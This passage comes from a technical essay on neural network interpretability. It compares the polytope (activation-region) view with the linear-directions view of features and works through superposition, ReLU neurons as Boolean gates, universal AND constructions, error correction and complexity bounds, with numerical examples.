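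The predicted class can change within a single region. There, each class score is a multiple of c plus a constant. Suppose the score for "cougar" is 2c + 5 and the score for "cheetah" is 3c + 1. The network then answers "cougar" up to c = 4 and "cheetah" beyond it, although no neuron has switched. The change depends on the constants, since without them "cheetah" would score higher at every positive c. So even a perfect map of the boundaries would not show how far a direction can be stretched before the network's answer changes.

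### Why regions are hard to take apart

Describing activations by features is useful largely because features combine. Sums of twenty directions can represent any combination of twenty independent properties. Clustering may need a separate cluster for every combination, which could mean 2²⁰ clusters, or about a million. Black and colleagues admit that they have no way to divide regions into parts that can be understood independently, and they are unsure whether the gains outweigh this drawback. They note that clustering is an extreme kind of sparse coding, in which each activation vector gets exactly one dictionary entry, and that a good description would allow several. The single meaning of a small region may itself be a combination of features, as Sharkey told a reader, and clustering cannot separate them.

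Black and colleagues suggest looking for an overcomplete set of directions in the space of codes, each corresponding roughly to a set of neurons, possibly in several layers, that switch together. If the sets had no neurons in common, one could understand the network by adding them up. Sharkey strongly expected the sets to interact, so adding them up would not always work, and he did not yet know how to solve this problem.

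Combinations of features are also Black and colleagues' main argument against relying on directions alone. Even with a perfect dictionary, each combination of active features produces its own interference, which can switch different neurons on or off. Suppose three features contribute 2, −1 and −1.5 to a neuron without a bias. The neuron is on when the first feature is active alone or with one of the others, since the sums are 2, 1 and 0.5, but it is off when all three are active, since the sum is −0.5. Black and colleagues argue that for most combinations it is hard to know which neurons will be on without doing the calculation. They concede that if interference were always negligible, one could predict a network's behavior without referring to regions.

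Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, put the problem into a formula. A ReLU layer without biases computes

ReLU(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and m(x) is the activation pattern. To explain the layer's output, one must therefore explain how m(x) depends on the input features. But the only general way to obtain m(x), Sharkey argues, is to run the layer and see which neurons are on, and that is the very computation in need of explanation. He calls ReLU layers "non-decomposable" for this reason.

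His remedy was a different kind of layer. A bilinear layer computes (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), so the linear function W₁x takes the place of the on/off pattern. If x is the sum of feature directions aᵢ with values zᵢ, the output is

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ (W₁aᵢ) ⊙ (W₂aⱼ).

Every term in a bilinear layer's output involves at most two features, so one can study the interactions pair by pair and add them up. Sharkey cites experiments by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers performed at least as well as ReLU layers in language models with about 120 million parameters.

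The charge of circularity is slightly overstated. Each bit of m(x) depends on whether a weighted sum of feature values is positive, and one can write down that rule and study it without running the network. It is still unclear whether the rules in trained networks are simple enough to be useful, for instance because only a few features determine each neuron's state.

The remaining conflict with the directions view is mild. The experiments are evidence against the idea that a direction keeps its meaning at every length and in every region, but they also revealed some directions that hold across a whole layer. Black and colleagues present regions as a modification of the directions view, and concede that their approach may add relatively little if networks use mainly linear representations.

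### Later tests and later views

Nobody seems to have repeated the three tests. Sharkey said there were no plans to release the code, because much of it relied on internal infrastructure. The closest later experiment is in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024). The residual stream is the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Janiak and colleagues took the vectors that two prompts produce after the first layer, moved from one to the other in a straight line, and measured how far the model's final activations shifted at 50 points along the line. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" and "in" respectively, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed gradually. Janiak and colleagues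 infer that the first pair lies in two different stable regions, within which the model's output is nearly constant, and that the second pair lies in a single region.

A repeat of the measurement used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models had no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. In one model family, though, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger models.

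These stable regions appear to be much larger than activation regions. In the smallest model, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign between one prompt and the other, while the output seemed to cross only one stable-region boundary. This is consistent with a feature being a group of many activation regions, in which case the individual region matters little. But Janiak and colleagues compared the signs only at the two ends of each path, so the comparison doesn't show where the signs changed. If most of the changes happen where the output jumps, activation boundaries do mark changes of meaning, as the second prediction requires. If the changes are spread evenly along the path, most boundaries have little to do with meaning.

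The researchers who proposed the polytope lens, Sharkey among them, have since diverged. Neel Nanda objected that transformers rescale their activations, which should favor directions over regions. Sharkey found this reasonable and replied that both could be meaningful. He added that if every boundary passed through the origin, regions would essentially be directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still treats how far the linear representation hypothesis holds as an open question.

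By then Sharkey was arguing, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), that the fundamental units are mechanisms, which are components of a network's weights, rather than regions or directions. The components must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. On this view, a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, and features have their geometry because particular mechanisms must act on particular regions of activation space. Sharkey acknowledges that the methods for finding such components are not yet robust or scalable enough to prove this.

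A co-author, Beren Millidge, favored directions. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge (2023) points out that researchers can often remove a concept from a model by erasing a linear subspace, and can combine separately trained changes to a model by adding them. He guesses that networks' feature representations are about 90% linear, though he calls this figure uncalibrated, and he sees superposition as the main remaining obstacle to understanding them. He also says he could be wrong because people may recognize only the linear features and miss the rest.

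## The case that directions are the basic unit

Directions can be the basic unit even in a nonlinear network. A feature can be a direction in one layer, and a nonlinear step can use it to compute a new feature that is a direction in the next. On this view, activation regions describe the nonlinear step, the meaning is in the directions before and after it, and ReLUs help compute new features from old ones and remove interference.

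### Nanda's objections

Nanda defended this view in the discussion under Black and colleagues' post. They had argued that the polytope lens becomes relevant only for what a perfectly linear model cannot explain. Nanda replied that the directions view never assumed a perfectly linear model. Researchers can interpret directions after a nonlinearity, and their task is to find out how the network gets from one set of meaningful directions to the next. A linear map could not do this alone, because it can only recombine the directions it receives. Nanda's example was a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2. It represents the numbers by directions for their sines and cosines, and its ReLU layer helps turn these into directions for the sines and cosines of the sum.

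Nanda also pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so the existence of polytopes is no evidence that they are a good unit of description. Black and colleagues acknowledge in the post that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions and must predict more to justify the added difficulty. According to *On polytopes*, some basic questions about a single high-dimensional polytope, such as how many edges it has, are known or conjectured to be NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

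The point about random networks also counts against directions, since a random network has directions too. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A plausible label for a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. It is better evidence if changing the feature changes the network's behavior as expected.

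Another reader asked how regions could replace the addition of features. One can put the duck in a photo on a sunny day by adding the "sunny day" direction to the activations. The reader guessed that the equivalent for codes would be to find the neurons that tend to be in the same state for all sunny photos and switch the duck's neurons to match. Black and colleagues called this one of the major questions to answer before polytopes can be really useful. One difficulty is that the codes of two vectors do not determine the code of their sum.

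Researchers hold stronger and weaker versions of the directions view. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes several versions of the linear representation hypothesis, some more plausible than others. Its author later wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong" in place of "could be wrong". Nanda's argument requires only that the variables a researcher wants to follow are directions both before and after the ReLU, which is a much weaker claim than the strong version.

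### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues' three feature directions, 120° apart in a plane, also show how regions can follow from directions. If the features have nonnegative values z₁, z₂ and z₃, the reading for the first is z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2, and the readings for the other two follow the same pattern.

| Feature values | Readings | After the ReLU | Output code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 100 |
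| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 110 |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 100 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 000 |

The second row has the right code, but its values are halved. In the third row, the weaker feature disappears from the code, which happens whenever it is less than half as strong as the other feature.

The boundaries of the three ReLUs pass through the origin and cut the plane into six 60° wedges. Three wedges are centered on the feature directions and have the codes 100, 010 and 001. The other three are centered on the sums of two directions and have the codes 110, 011 and 101. The code 111 never occurs because the three readings always sum to zero. Each wedge therefore corresponds to a set of features, and when the reading works, the output code is the support, the set of active features. The three directions alone determine the regions.

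The example also shows why codes do not add. The first feature alone has the code 100 and the second alone has 010. Their sum has the code 110 if they are equally strong, but 100 if the second is only 0.4 times as strong as the first.

A researcher who knows the code can easily correct the halved values. In the wedge with the code 110, the two positive readings are r₁ = z₁ − z₂/2 and r₂ = z₂ − z₁/2. Solving for the first feature value gives z₁ = (4/3)(r₁ + r₂/2), so readings of 0.5 and 0.5 give z₁ = 1. The formulas differ in the other wedges, so recovering the magnitudes requires knowing the region first.

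This match between regions and supports depends on having one ReLU per feature, as an ideal sparse autoencoder would. A network's own layer presumably has fewer neurons than features, so its activation pattern cannot have a separate entry for each feature.

### ReLUs as a filter for interference

A still smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows how much the ReLU contributes. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so x = z₁ − z₂. Each is present, with value 1, independently and with probability p. ReLU(x) recovers z₁ and ReLU(−x) recovers z₂, except when both features are present and cancel. If p is 1%, this happens once in 10,000 inputs on average, and the ReLU readings explain 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear reading explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A low score for a linear classifier therefore doesn't prove that a feature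 is absent from a layer.

Sharing the dimension also produces less error than giving it to one feature and ignoring the other. When p is 1%, the average squared error is 0.0002 with sharing, compared with 0.01 when one feature is ignored.

In both examples, the interference on inactive features is negative when only one feature is active, so a plain ReLU removes it. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can avoid positive dot products with one another, so a layer with more features than that needs a negative bias to remove the remaining interference. For example, Elhage and colleagues found five directions spaced 72° apart in a plane in trained toy models. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 brings the two false positive readings down to zero, but it also lowers the correct one to 0.69.

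Black and colleagues describe the same mechanism with neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that needs both to be on can detect cars without responding to any of the other objects on its own. However, a photo with a cat's ear and a dog's nose would also switch it on. This works as long as such combinations are rare.

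### Reading many features at once

With thousands of features, the interference is a sum of many small terms. Random directions in a layer of d dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d, positive or negative. If k features are active and all their contributions to a reading have the same sign, the error is about k/√d. Keeping that error below a tolerance ε takes about (k/ε)² dimensions.

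Garg and colleagues consider m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of which are nonzero at once. One fixed linear map must estimate every value to within ε for every such combination. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k²·log m is enough for any fixed ε, and that (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary, up to a constant factor. The lower bound applies when ε is below one half and m is much larger than k³.

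The lower bound holds even if the read-off vectors differ from the feature directions. The table of dot products between read-off vectors and directions has entries near 1 on its diagonal, and its rank is at most d. If d is too small, the table must also have sizable off-diagonal entries within every large subset of the features. Garg and colleagues use a theorem about graphs to show that at least one read-off vector must then pick up interference from 2k other features. The interference from at least k of these has the same sign. Activating those k together while the vector's own feature is absent makes its reading too large or too small.

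Adding a ReLU and a bias to each reading does not avoid this. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output can separate inputs that have a feature from those that lack it, a threshold on the linear reading can too. Garg and colleagues prove that even this yes-or-no task needs nearly k² dimensions if it must succeed for every combination. A ReLU acts on each reading separately, after interference has entered it, and responds the same way to a signal and to interference of the same size.

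Sparse optimization instead solves for all the feature values together, choosing those that reproduce x exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the example with three directions at 120°, adding the same amount to every value leaves x unchanged, because the directions cancel. If values cannot be negative, the smallest sum comes from lowering all three equally until one reaches zero. The method therefore recovers both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.4, 0) exactly. It fails when all three features are active, returning (2, 1, 0) for (3, 2, 1).

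The classical theorem of compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery of every combination of k of the m features with a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). It assumes that x is exactly a sum of k known directions, with no noise. The directions must also satisfy restricted isometry, which requires any weighted sum of a few of them to have nearly the length it would have if they were perpendicular. Random directions usually meet this condition. Shi and colleagues note that wide angles alone are not enough, because the three directions in the plane are as far apart as possible and still add up to zero.

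### Typical combinations

A network may not need to handle the unluckiest combination of features. If the contributions to a reading have independent random signs, they mostly cancel, and the interference is about √k/√d instead of k/√d. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. For one combination of at most k features, fixed in advance, and for random feature directions, all m linear readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

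d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

This version of the formula is for activations without noise. The feature values can have any distribution between −1 and 1, as long as it does not depend on the directions.

For a million features, ten of them active, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination needs about 25,800 for the same tolerance and a 99% chance that the random directions work. Doubling the number of active features doubles Vompa's figure and quadruples theirs.

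For typical combinations, then, linear readings need roughly as few dimensions as sparse optimization does, but they are much less exact. A tolerance just under 0.5 is enough to distinguish a feature with value 1 from an absent one, while estimating the feature's value to within 0.1 takes 25 times as many dimensions, or about 38,000 in the example.

Trained directions are not random, and training could make common combinations easier to read than the formula suggests. Vompa calls the connection between the guarantee and real language models speculative, but tests whether better reading methods find more in real activations. It compares sparse autoencoders that represent each activation vector with up to 32 latents. One kind reads all the latents in a single step and keeps the 32 largest. Another uses matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting latent, subtracts its contribution from the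 activation vector and repeats this on what is left.

Vompa replaced the activations of the language model Qwen3-4B with the reconstructions, which raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100 for the single-step method and by 0.041 for matching pursuit. In the image model CLIP, the corresponding increases were 0.056 and 0.020. A different iterative method also helped in CLIP, but when run for 16 steps in Qwen3-4B, it raised the loss by 0.132, more than the single-step method did.

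These gains suggest that single-step readings miss some of the information in the activations, but they do not suggest that the network can use it. The next layer can read its input with only one linear map and one nonlinearity. Vompa answers that a transformer could refine its estimates over several layers, since transformers can in principle carry out iterative methods of this kind.

### Does the view explain why scale matters?

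The directions view still needs an explanation of the range over which a direction is valid. If ReLUs filter out interference, that range can be calculated. Saying that the cougar turned into a cheetah only because its activations had left the usual range would assume what needs to be explained.

In the example with five directions in a plane, a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings when one feature is active with value 1. If the value doubles, the interference on the two neighboring features doubles to 0.62, which exceeds the bias, so both switch on although neither is present. If the value falls below 0.31, the active feature itself reads as zero. In general, if every bias is −b and the largest dot product between two directions is μ, a single active feature gives the right code for values between b and b/μ. The largest valid value is therefore 1/μ times the smallest, which is about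 3 times for the five directions and 10 times when the largest dot product is 0.1.

If this explanation is right, activating a feature too strongly should also switch on features whose directions overlap with its own. A cougar turning into a cheetah would fit this prediction well if the two animals have similar directions, but a proper test would require measuring the overlaps first and then predicting the changes.

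The calculation also needs the biases, so the directions alone are not enough to find where the valid range ends. The limits of the range are the points where a ReLU switches on or off, which are boundaries between activation regions. When several features are active, their interference adds up, so the range for each feature depends on the strengths of the others.

Transformers avoid part of the problem by rescaling each layer's input vector to a roughly constant length. Doubling the whole vector before rescaling then has almost no effect on what the layer receives. Doubling would not make the features easier to tell apart anyway, because rescaling multiplies a feature's signal and its interference by the same factor, as Vompa notes. Nanda thought rescaling favors directions because the scaling factor depends on every feature present, so a network can hardly control it. Black and colleagues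 replied that each layer is still nonlinear, and that it would be good to know whether the preference for directions is strong enough to make polytopes unnecessary.

Rescaling makes the value a layer receives for one feature depend on the others. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions have the values 3 and 4, and the network divides the vector by its length, 5. The layer receives 0.6 and 0.8. If the first feature doubles to 6, the layer receives 0.83 and 0.55, so a neuron that switches on at 0.7 no longer detects the second feature, even though that feature has not changed. One reader suggested that some GPT-2 models might reduce this problem because they seem to have one direction with a very large value, which might preserve information about scale. If the example included a third perpendicular direction with a constant value of 100, doubling the first feature would lower the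 value received for the second by only about 0.1%.

A vector's overall length can also affect later layers. A transformer adds each layer's output to the original vector, not to the rescaled one. If the original vector is twice as long, the same output turns it by a smaller angle, so the next layer receives a vector pointing in a different direction.

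## The case that the code is computed from features: ReLU neurons as Boolean gates

A neuron's bit depends on whether a weighted sum of feature values exceeds a threshold. If features are either true or false, the bit is a Boolean function of them. The features and weights would then determine the activation patterns, so the patterns would need no separate explanation.

### One neuron as a gate

Let x₁ and x₂ be features with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes their logical AND:

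| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the activation vector x is the sum of the directions aᵢ of the features that are present, then the neuron is on when the sum of w·aᵢ over those features, plus b, is positive. Functions of this form are called threshold functions. They include AND, OR and "at least three of these ten", but not exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. To see why, write wᵢ for w·aᵢ. A neuron that computed XOR would be on when only one feature is present, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b would both be positive, and so would their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It would be off when neither or both are present, so b and w₁ + w₂ + b would both be zero or negative. But these also add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which is a contradiction.

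XOR can still be a direction after the layer, because it equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Similarly, OR equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂). Every Boolean function of a few features is a weighted sum of the features, their ANDs and a constant, so it is natural to start with ANDs.

### All pairs from shared neurons

If each pair of features had its own neuron, every neuron would be monosemantic, but m features would need m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features. Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute these ANDs with far fewer neurons if only a few features are present at once. In their task, universal AND, a dot product with the layer's activations must give the AND of any pair with an error below some tolerance ε.

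Each feature is connected to each neuron at random with a small probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs n − 1 when n of its connected features are present, or zero when none are, so it is on only when at least two are present. The AND of features 1 and 2 is read by averaging the activations of the neurons connected to both.

Suppose that four neurons, A to D, read both feature 1 and feature 2, and that A also reads feature 5.

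| Features present | Activations of A, B, C, D | Code | Reading of "1 AND 2" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1000 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1111 | 5/4 | 1 |

In the third row, neuron A is on because two of its features are present, but not the two in question. Averaging over four neurons reduces this error to a quarter, and averaging over more would usually reduce it further.

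As long as no neuron has more than two of its features present, every activation is 0 or 1, and the code contains the same information as the activations. Magnitude matters in the last row, where A outputs 2. The extra magnitude only adds error when reading pairs. Counting the share of the four neurons that are on would give a reading of exactly 1 for features 1, 2 and 5. But the magnitude does show that A has three of its features present, which its bit cannot show.

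The activation of such a neuron also has an exact formula. If n of its features are present, with n at least 1, the activation is n − 1, which equals the number of pairs among those features, minus the number of triples, plus the number of groups of four, and so on. For example, if features 1, 2 and 5 are present, there are three pairs and one triple, so the activation is 2. The activation can therefore be decomposed into a weighted sum of ANDs. This resembles the bilinear layers that Sharkey proposed, since the product of two true-or-false features is their AND. A ReLU neuron also adds terms for larger groups, but these seldom matter when features are sparse.

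### How many neurons this takes

With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of 5%, each feature connects to about 500 neurons, each pair of features shares about 25, and each triple shares about 1.25. If five features are present, about 214 neurons have an activation of 1, about 11 have an activation of 2, and nearly all the rest are off. The average reading for a pair is about 0.02 if neither feature is present, 0.2 if one is, and 1.15 if both are. For a typical pair, a threshold between 0.2 and 1.15 therefore correctly separates the case where both features are present from the other cases. This requires a fiftieth as many neurons as using a separate neuron for each pair.

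Of the 499,500 pairs, those with the fewest neurons in common will by chance share only five or six. For such a pair, some other feature is probably also an input to three of those neurons. If that feature is present together with one member of the pair, the pair's reading is 0.5 or 0.6 instead of 0.

The theorem covers every pair and every input with at most s features present, so its proof has to rule out such accidents. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²m/√d for a layer of d neurons. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons, so it is extremely unlikely that any pair shares far fewer. About log²m/√d of those shared neurons, as a fraction, are also connected to any given third feature. This fraction shrinks as the layer gets wider, which reduces the error. The proof bounds the error by a multiple of log⁴m/√d, so a width proportional to log⁸m/ε² is enough. This holds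 when s is fixed, m is large and the features are basis-aligned, meaning each has its own input coordinate.

For large enough m, log⁸m is far below m², but Shi and colleagues warn against taking it as a practical estimate. For a million features, log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ in base 2, while one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. With a tolerance of 0.1, the factor 1/ε² raises the first figure to 2.5 × 10¹², so the shared construction would need more neurons. These numbers leave out the theorem's unspecified constant, and a looser guarantee would need fewer neurons, but the theorem does not show that sharing neurons reduces the number needed at realistic sizes. A reader of the blog post that first described the construction, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (2024), noticed a similar problem at small sizes. With 100 features and 100 neurons, the formula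 for the connection probability gives 2.12, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Separable features and precisely readable features

Whether the outputs of one layer can serve as inputs to the next depends on how well they can be read. Hänni and colleagues distinguish two standards. A feature f is weakly linearly represented, or linearly separable, if there is a vector r such that r·x is larger for every activation vector with the feature than for any without it. Features are ε-linearly represented if each has a read-off vector r (possibly with a constant added) such that

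|r·x − f| < ε

for every input, where f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Every reading must then lie close to 0 or close to 1, which leaves a clear gap between the two groups.

The AND of two features can be linearly separable even when no neuron has computed it. For features x₁ and x₂ that are each 0 or 1, the linear reading (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when none, one or both are present, so a threshold of 1/2 picks out the AND. This reading differs from the AND's true value by 1/4 in every case, and a ReLU layer can reduce that error.

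If readings of two features are each within ε of their true values, a further ReLU neuron can compute the AND of the features to within 2ε by adding the readings and subtracting 1. If both features are present, its output is within 2ε of 1. If only one is present, the output is between 0 and 2ε, and if neither is, it is 0.

Features can be separable without a gap between the inputs where they are true and the inputs where they are false. Let the inputs be the points of a square with coordinates between −1 and 1, and let f₁ be true when the first coordinate is positive and f₂ true when the second is. The points (0.001, 1) and (−0.001, 1) are almost identical, but f₁ AND f₂ is true at the first and false at the second. A layer with finite weights changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so it cannot output values near 1 wherever the AND is true and near 0 wherever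 it is false, since such points can be arbitrarily close together.

Hänni and colleagues use this square to argue for a stronger claim, that no ReLU layer makes the AND even separable. The example does not show this, because three neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when both features are true. The example works if f₂ is also true at zero, so that the AND is true at (1, 0) and false at (0, 1). Any reading of a ReLU layer is continuous. Since the AND is false just below (1, 0) and true just to the right of (0, 1), a separating reading could be no higher at (1, 0) than at (0, 1). But it would have to be higher, because the AND is true at (1, 0) and false at (0, 1). The stronger claim therefore holds, but it depends on inputs that lie exactly on a boundary. In practice the missing gap is the more serious problem,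 because even slight interference can push a reading across the threshold.

The tolerance ε cannot be zero in a layer with more features than dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that if each of F features in d dimensions reads as 1 when present alone, the average squared interference of one feature on another's reading is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). For three features in a plane, this limit is 1/4. Three directions 120° apart reach it exactly, because each interferes with the others by −1/2. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square interference is at least about 0.03. A threshold can still recover exactly which features are present, as long as the total error in each reading stays below one half.

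### Gates that read features in superposition

So far every feature has had its own input coordinate. If the input is in superposition, a neuron's weight vector can instead be the sum of its features' read-off vectors. The dot product of the weight vector with the activation vector is then roughly the number of those features that are present. In this construction, the hyperplanes that bound the layer's activation regions follow from the read-off vectors, so the features explain where the regions are.

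Each reading now carries interference, which raises the required width. The theorem in the body of *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives a width of √m/ε² times some power of log m, again for a fixed number of features present. The paper's abstract gives a larger width, about m^(2/3). Shi and colleagues also give an exponent of 1/2, but a rough estimate for random subsets supports the abstract's 2/3. If the individual errors have random signs, a neuron that reads a fraction p of the m features picks up total interference of about √(pm/d). With p close to 1/√d, this is small only when d is well above m^(2/3). For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000, before the logarithmic factors.

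Interference also makes the bits less reliable than the activations. With a bias of −1, a neuron with exactly one of its features present receives 1 − 1 = 0, which lies exactly on its hyperplane, so any positive interference turns it on. In the example with 10,000 neurons and five features present, about 2,000 neurons are in this position. If interference turns on half of them, about 1,000 neurons are wrongly on and only about 226 are correctly on. The false activations are tiny, so they hardly change an average of activations, but they make the activation pattern mostly noise. A bias of −1.5 would solve this, since a neuron with one feature present would stay off unless interference exceeded 0.5. Whether the code is a clean function of the features therefore depends on the biases.

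Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how many dimensions such bits need to be reliable. They store m true-or-false features in random directions, with k of them present, and give each pair its own threshold unit. The unit adds the readings of its two features and is on if the sum exceeds 3/2. A reading typically has an error of about √(k/d). Among the k features that are present the largest error is about √(2 ln k) times that, and among the m − k absent ones it is about √(2 ln(m − k)) times that. The worst pair with one present feature has both errors at once, and their sum must stay below 1/2, which gives

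d ≈ 4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

For a million features with ten present, this is about 2,200 dimensions. With that many, all 500 billion ANDs are very likely to be correct at once, though they take 500 billion units. Far more pairs have one feature present than two, so a threshold slightly above 3/2 works better. With the best threshold, about 1,400 dimensions are enough. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m/k.

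### Error correction

If each layer doubles the error of its readings, an error of 1% exceeds one half after six layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. Its basic part is a soft step made of two ReLUs,

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3),

which is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises steadily, and stays at 1 from x = 2/3 onwards. A reading of 0.2 becomes exactly 0 and a reading of 0.8 becomes exactly 1.

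The layer assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/s) coordinates, with a random sign for each, and adds the feature's reading to these coordinates with those signs. Copies of the soft step then round each coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. Applying the step to every feature separately would take two neurons per feature and end the superposition. If the interference at a coordinate is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. Some errors remain, because three or more present features may share a coordinate and add up to more than 2, and because the new directions overlap. The new interference is about √(s/d), up to a logarithmic factor.

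The correcting layer works only if the incoming interference is below roughly d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)s^(1/4)). Corrections can be repeated only if the interference left by each one is below this threshold at the next, which limits m to about (d/s)^1.5. This limit is the source of the exponent 2/3 in the deep construction. Hänni and colleagues state, with only a sketch of the proof, that a network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L can compute a Boolean circuit with m gates per layer and L layers. The network succeeds on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s features are present at every step.

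The soft step also shows how an activation region can represent a feature's value. When the input is below 1/3, both neurons are off, and when it is above 2/3, both are on and their slopes cancel. Small input changes don't affect the output in either region, so the regions correspond to "absent" and "present". Hänni and colleagues mention that Heimersheim and Mendel found similar plateaus around GPT-2 small's activation vectors, where small changes hardly affected the output. They call this weak evidence for error correction. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues later described would also fit this explanation.

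### Storing features and computing them

A layer can store exponentially many features if few are present at once. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing new features requires a much larger network. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, given suitable parameters.

Their proof is a counting argument. Given m′ pairs of features, one can assign their ANDs to the outputs in m′! different orders. Each order is a different function, so for almost all of them the parameters must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows as m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million 8-bit parameters, which is one square layer of about 1,500 neurons. For a network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, the width must be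 at least proportional to √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features in this sense.

The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is below half. Adler and Shavit use one test input for each of the m′ pairs, with only those two features present. If the test inputs covered all possible pairs and m′ were small, a network that always answered "false" would be right almost every time. A somewhat weaker bound holds if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

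They also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′·log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. It gives exact answers when at most two features are present. With v features present, the width grows by a factor of about v·2ᵛ·log m, which exceeds 10,000 for ten features even without the logarithm. Some limit on the number of present features seems unavoidable, because a single layer that handled any number of them with substantially fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption about how hard it is to find two perpendicular vectors in a long list.

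For features that occur in few of the required ANDs, the network uses what Adler and Shavit call output channels. Each AND gets a random set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to all of them. In an example from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025), features 3 and 6 both connect to neurons 4 and 10, so each neuron computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Universal AND instead gives each input a random set of neurons and relies on the overlap between any two sets to compute the AND of their inputs. This suits features that occur in many ANDs, and Adler and Shavit use a version of it for those.

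Universal AND does not contradict the lower bound, even though it computes about m²/2 ANDs, for which √m′ is about 0.7m, with far fewer than m neurons. It is one fixed task, so the layer's weights need not specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. To get a particular list of ANDs, one would have to write it into the read-off vectors, which the layer's width does not include. Adler and Shavit instead require the chosen outputs themselves to end up in superposition, ready for the next layer. *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), from Apollo Research, extends the framework from gates to whole small networks and reaches a similar conclusion. The number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total number of parameters, not on their number of neurons.

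### How codes and directions fit together

In the basis-aligned construction, if only features 1 and 2 are present, the neurons that read both have an activation of 1 and all others are off. The code for this input is therefore the same as its activation vector. This vector is the feature direction of "1 AND 2", and dividing it by the number of neurons that read both features gives the read-off vector. When more features are present, the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the pairs present, with corrections where one neuron reads three or more of those features. This is the weighted sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes.

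A neuron is on if at least one of the pairs present turns it on, so the input's code is the union of its pairs' codes. Black and colleagues had no general rule for combining codes. This one works because all the connections are positive; with negative weights, one feature can switch off a neuron that others have switched on.

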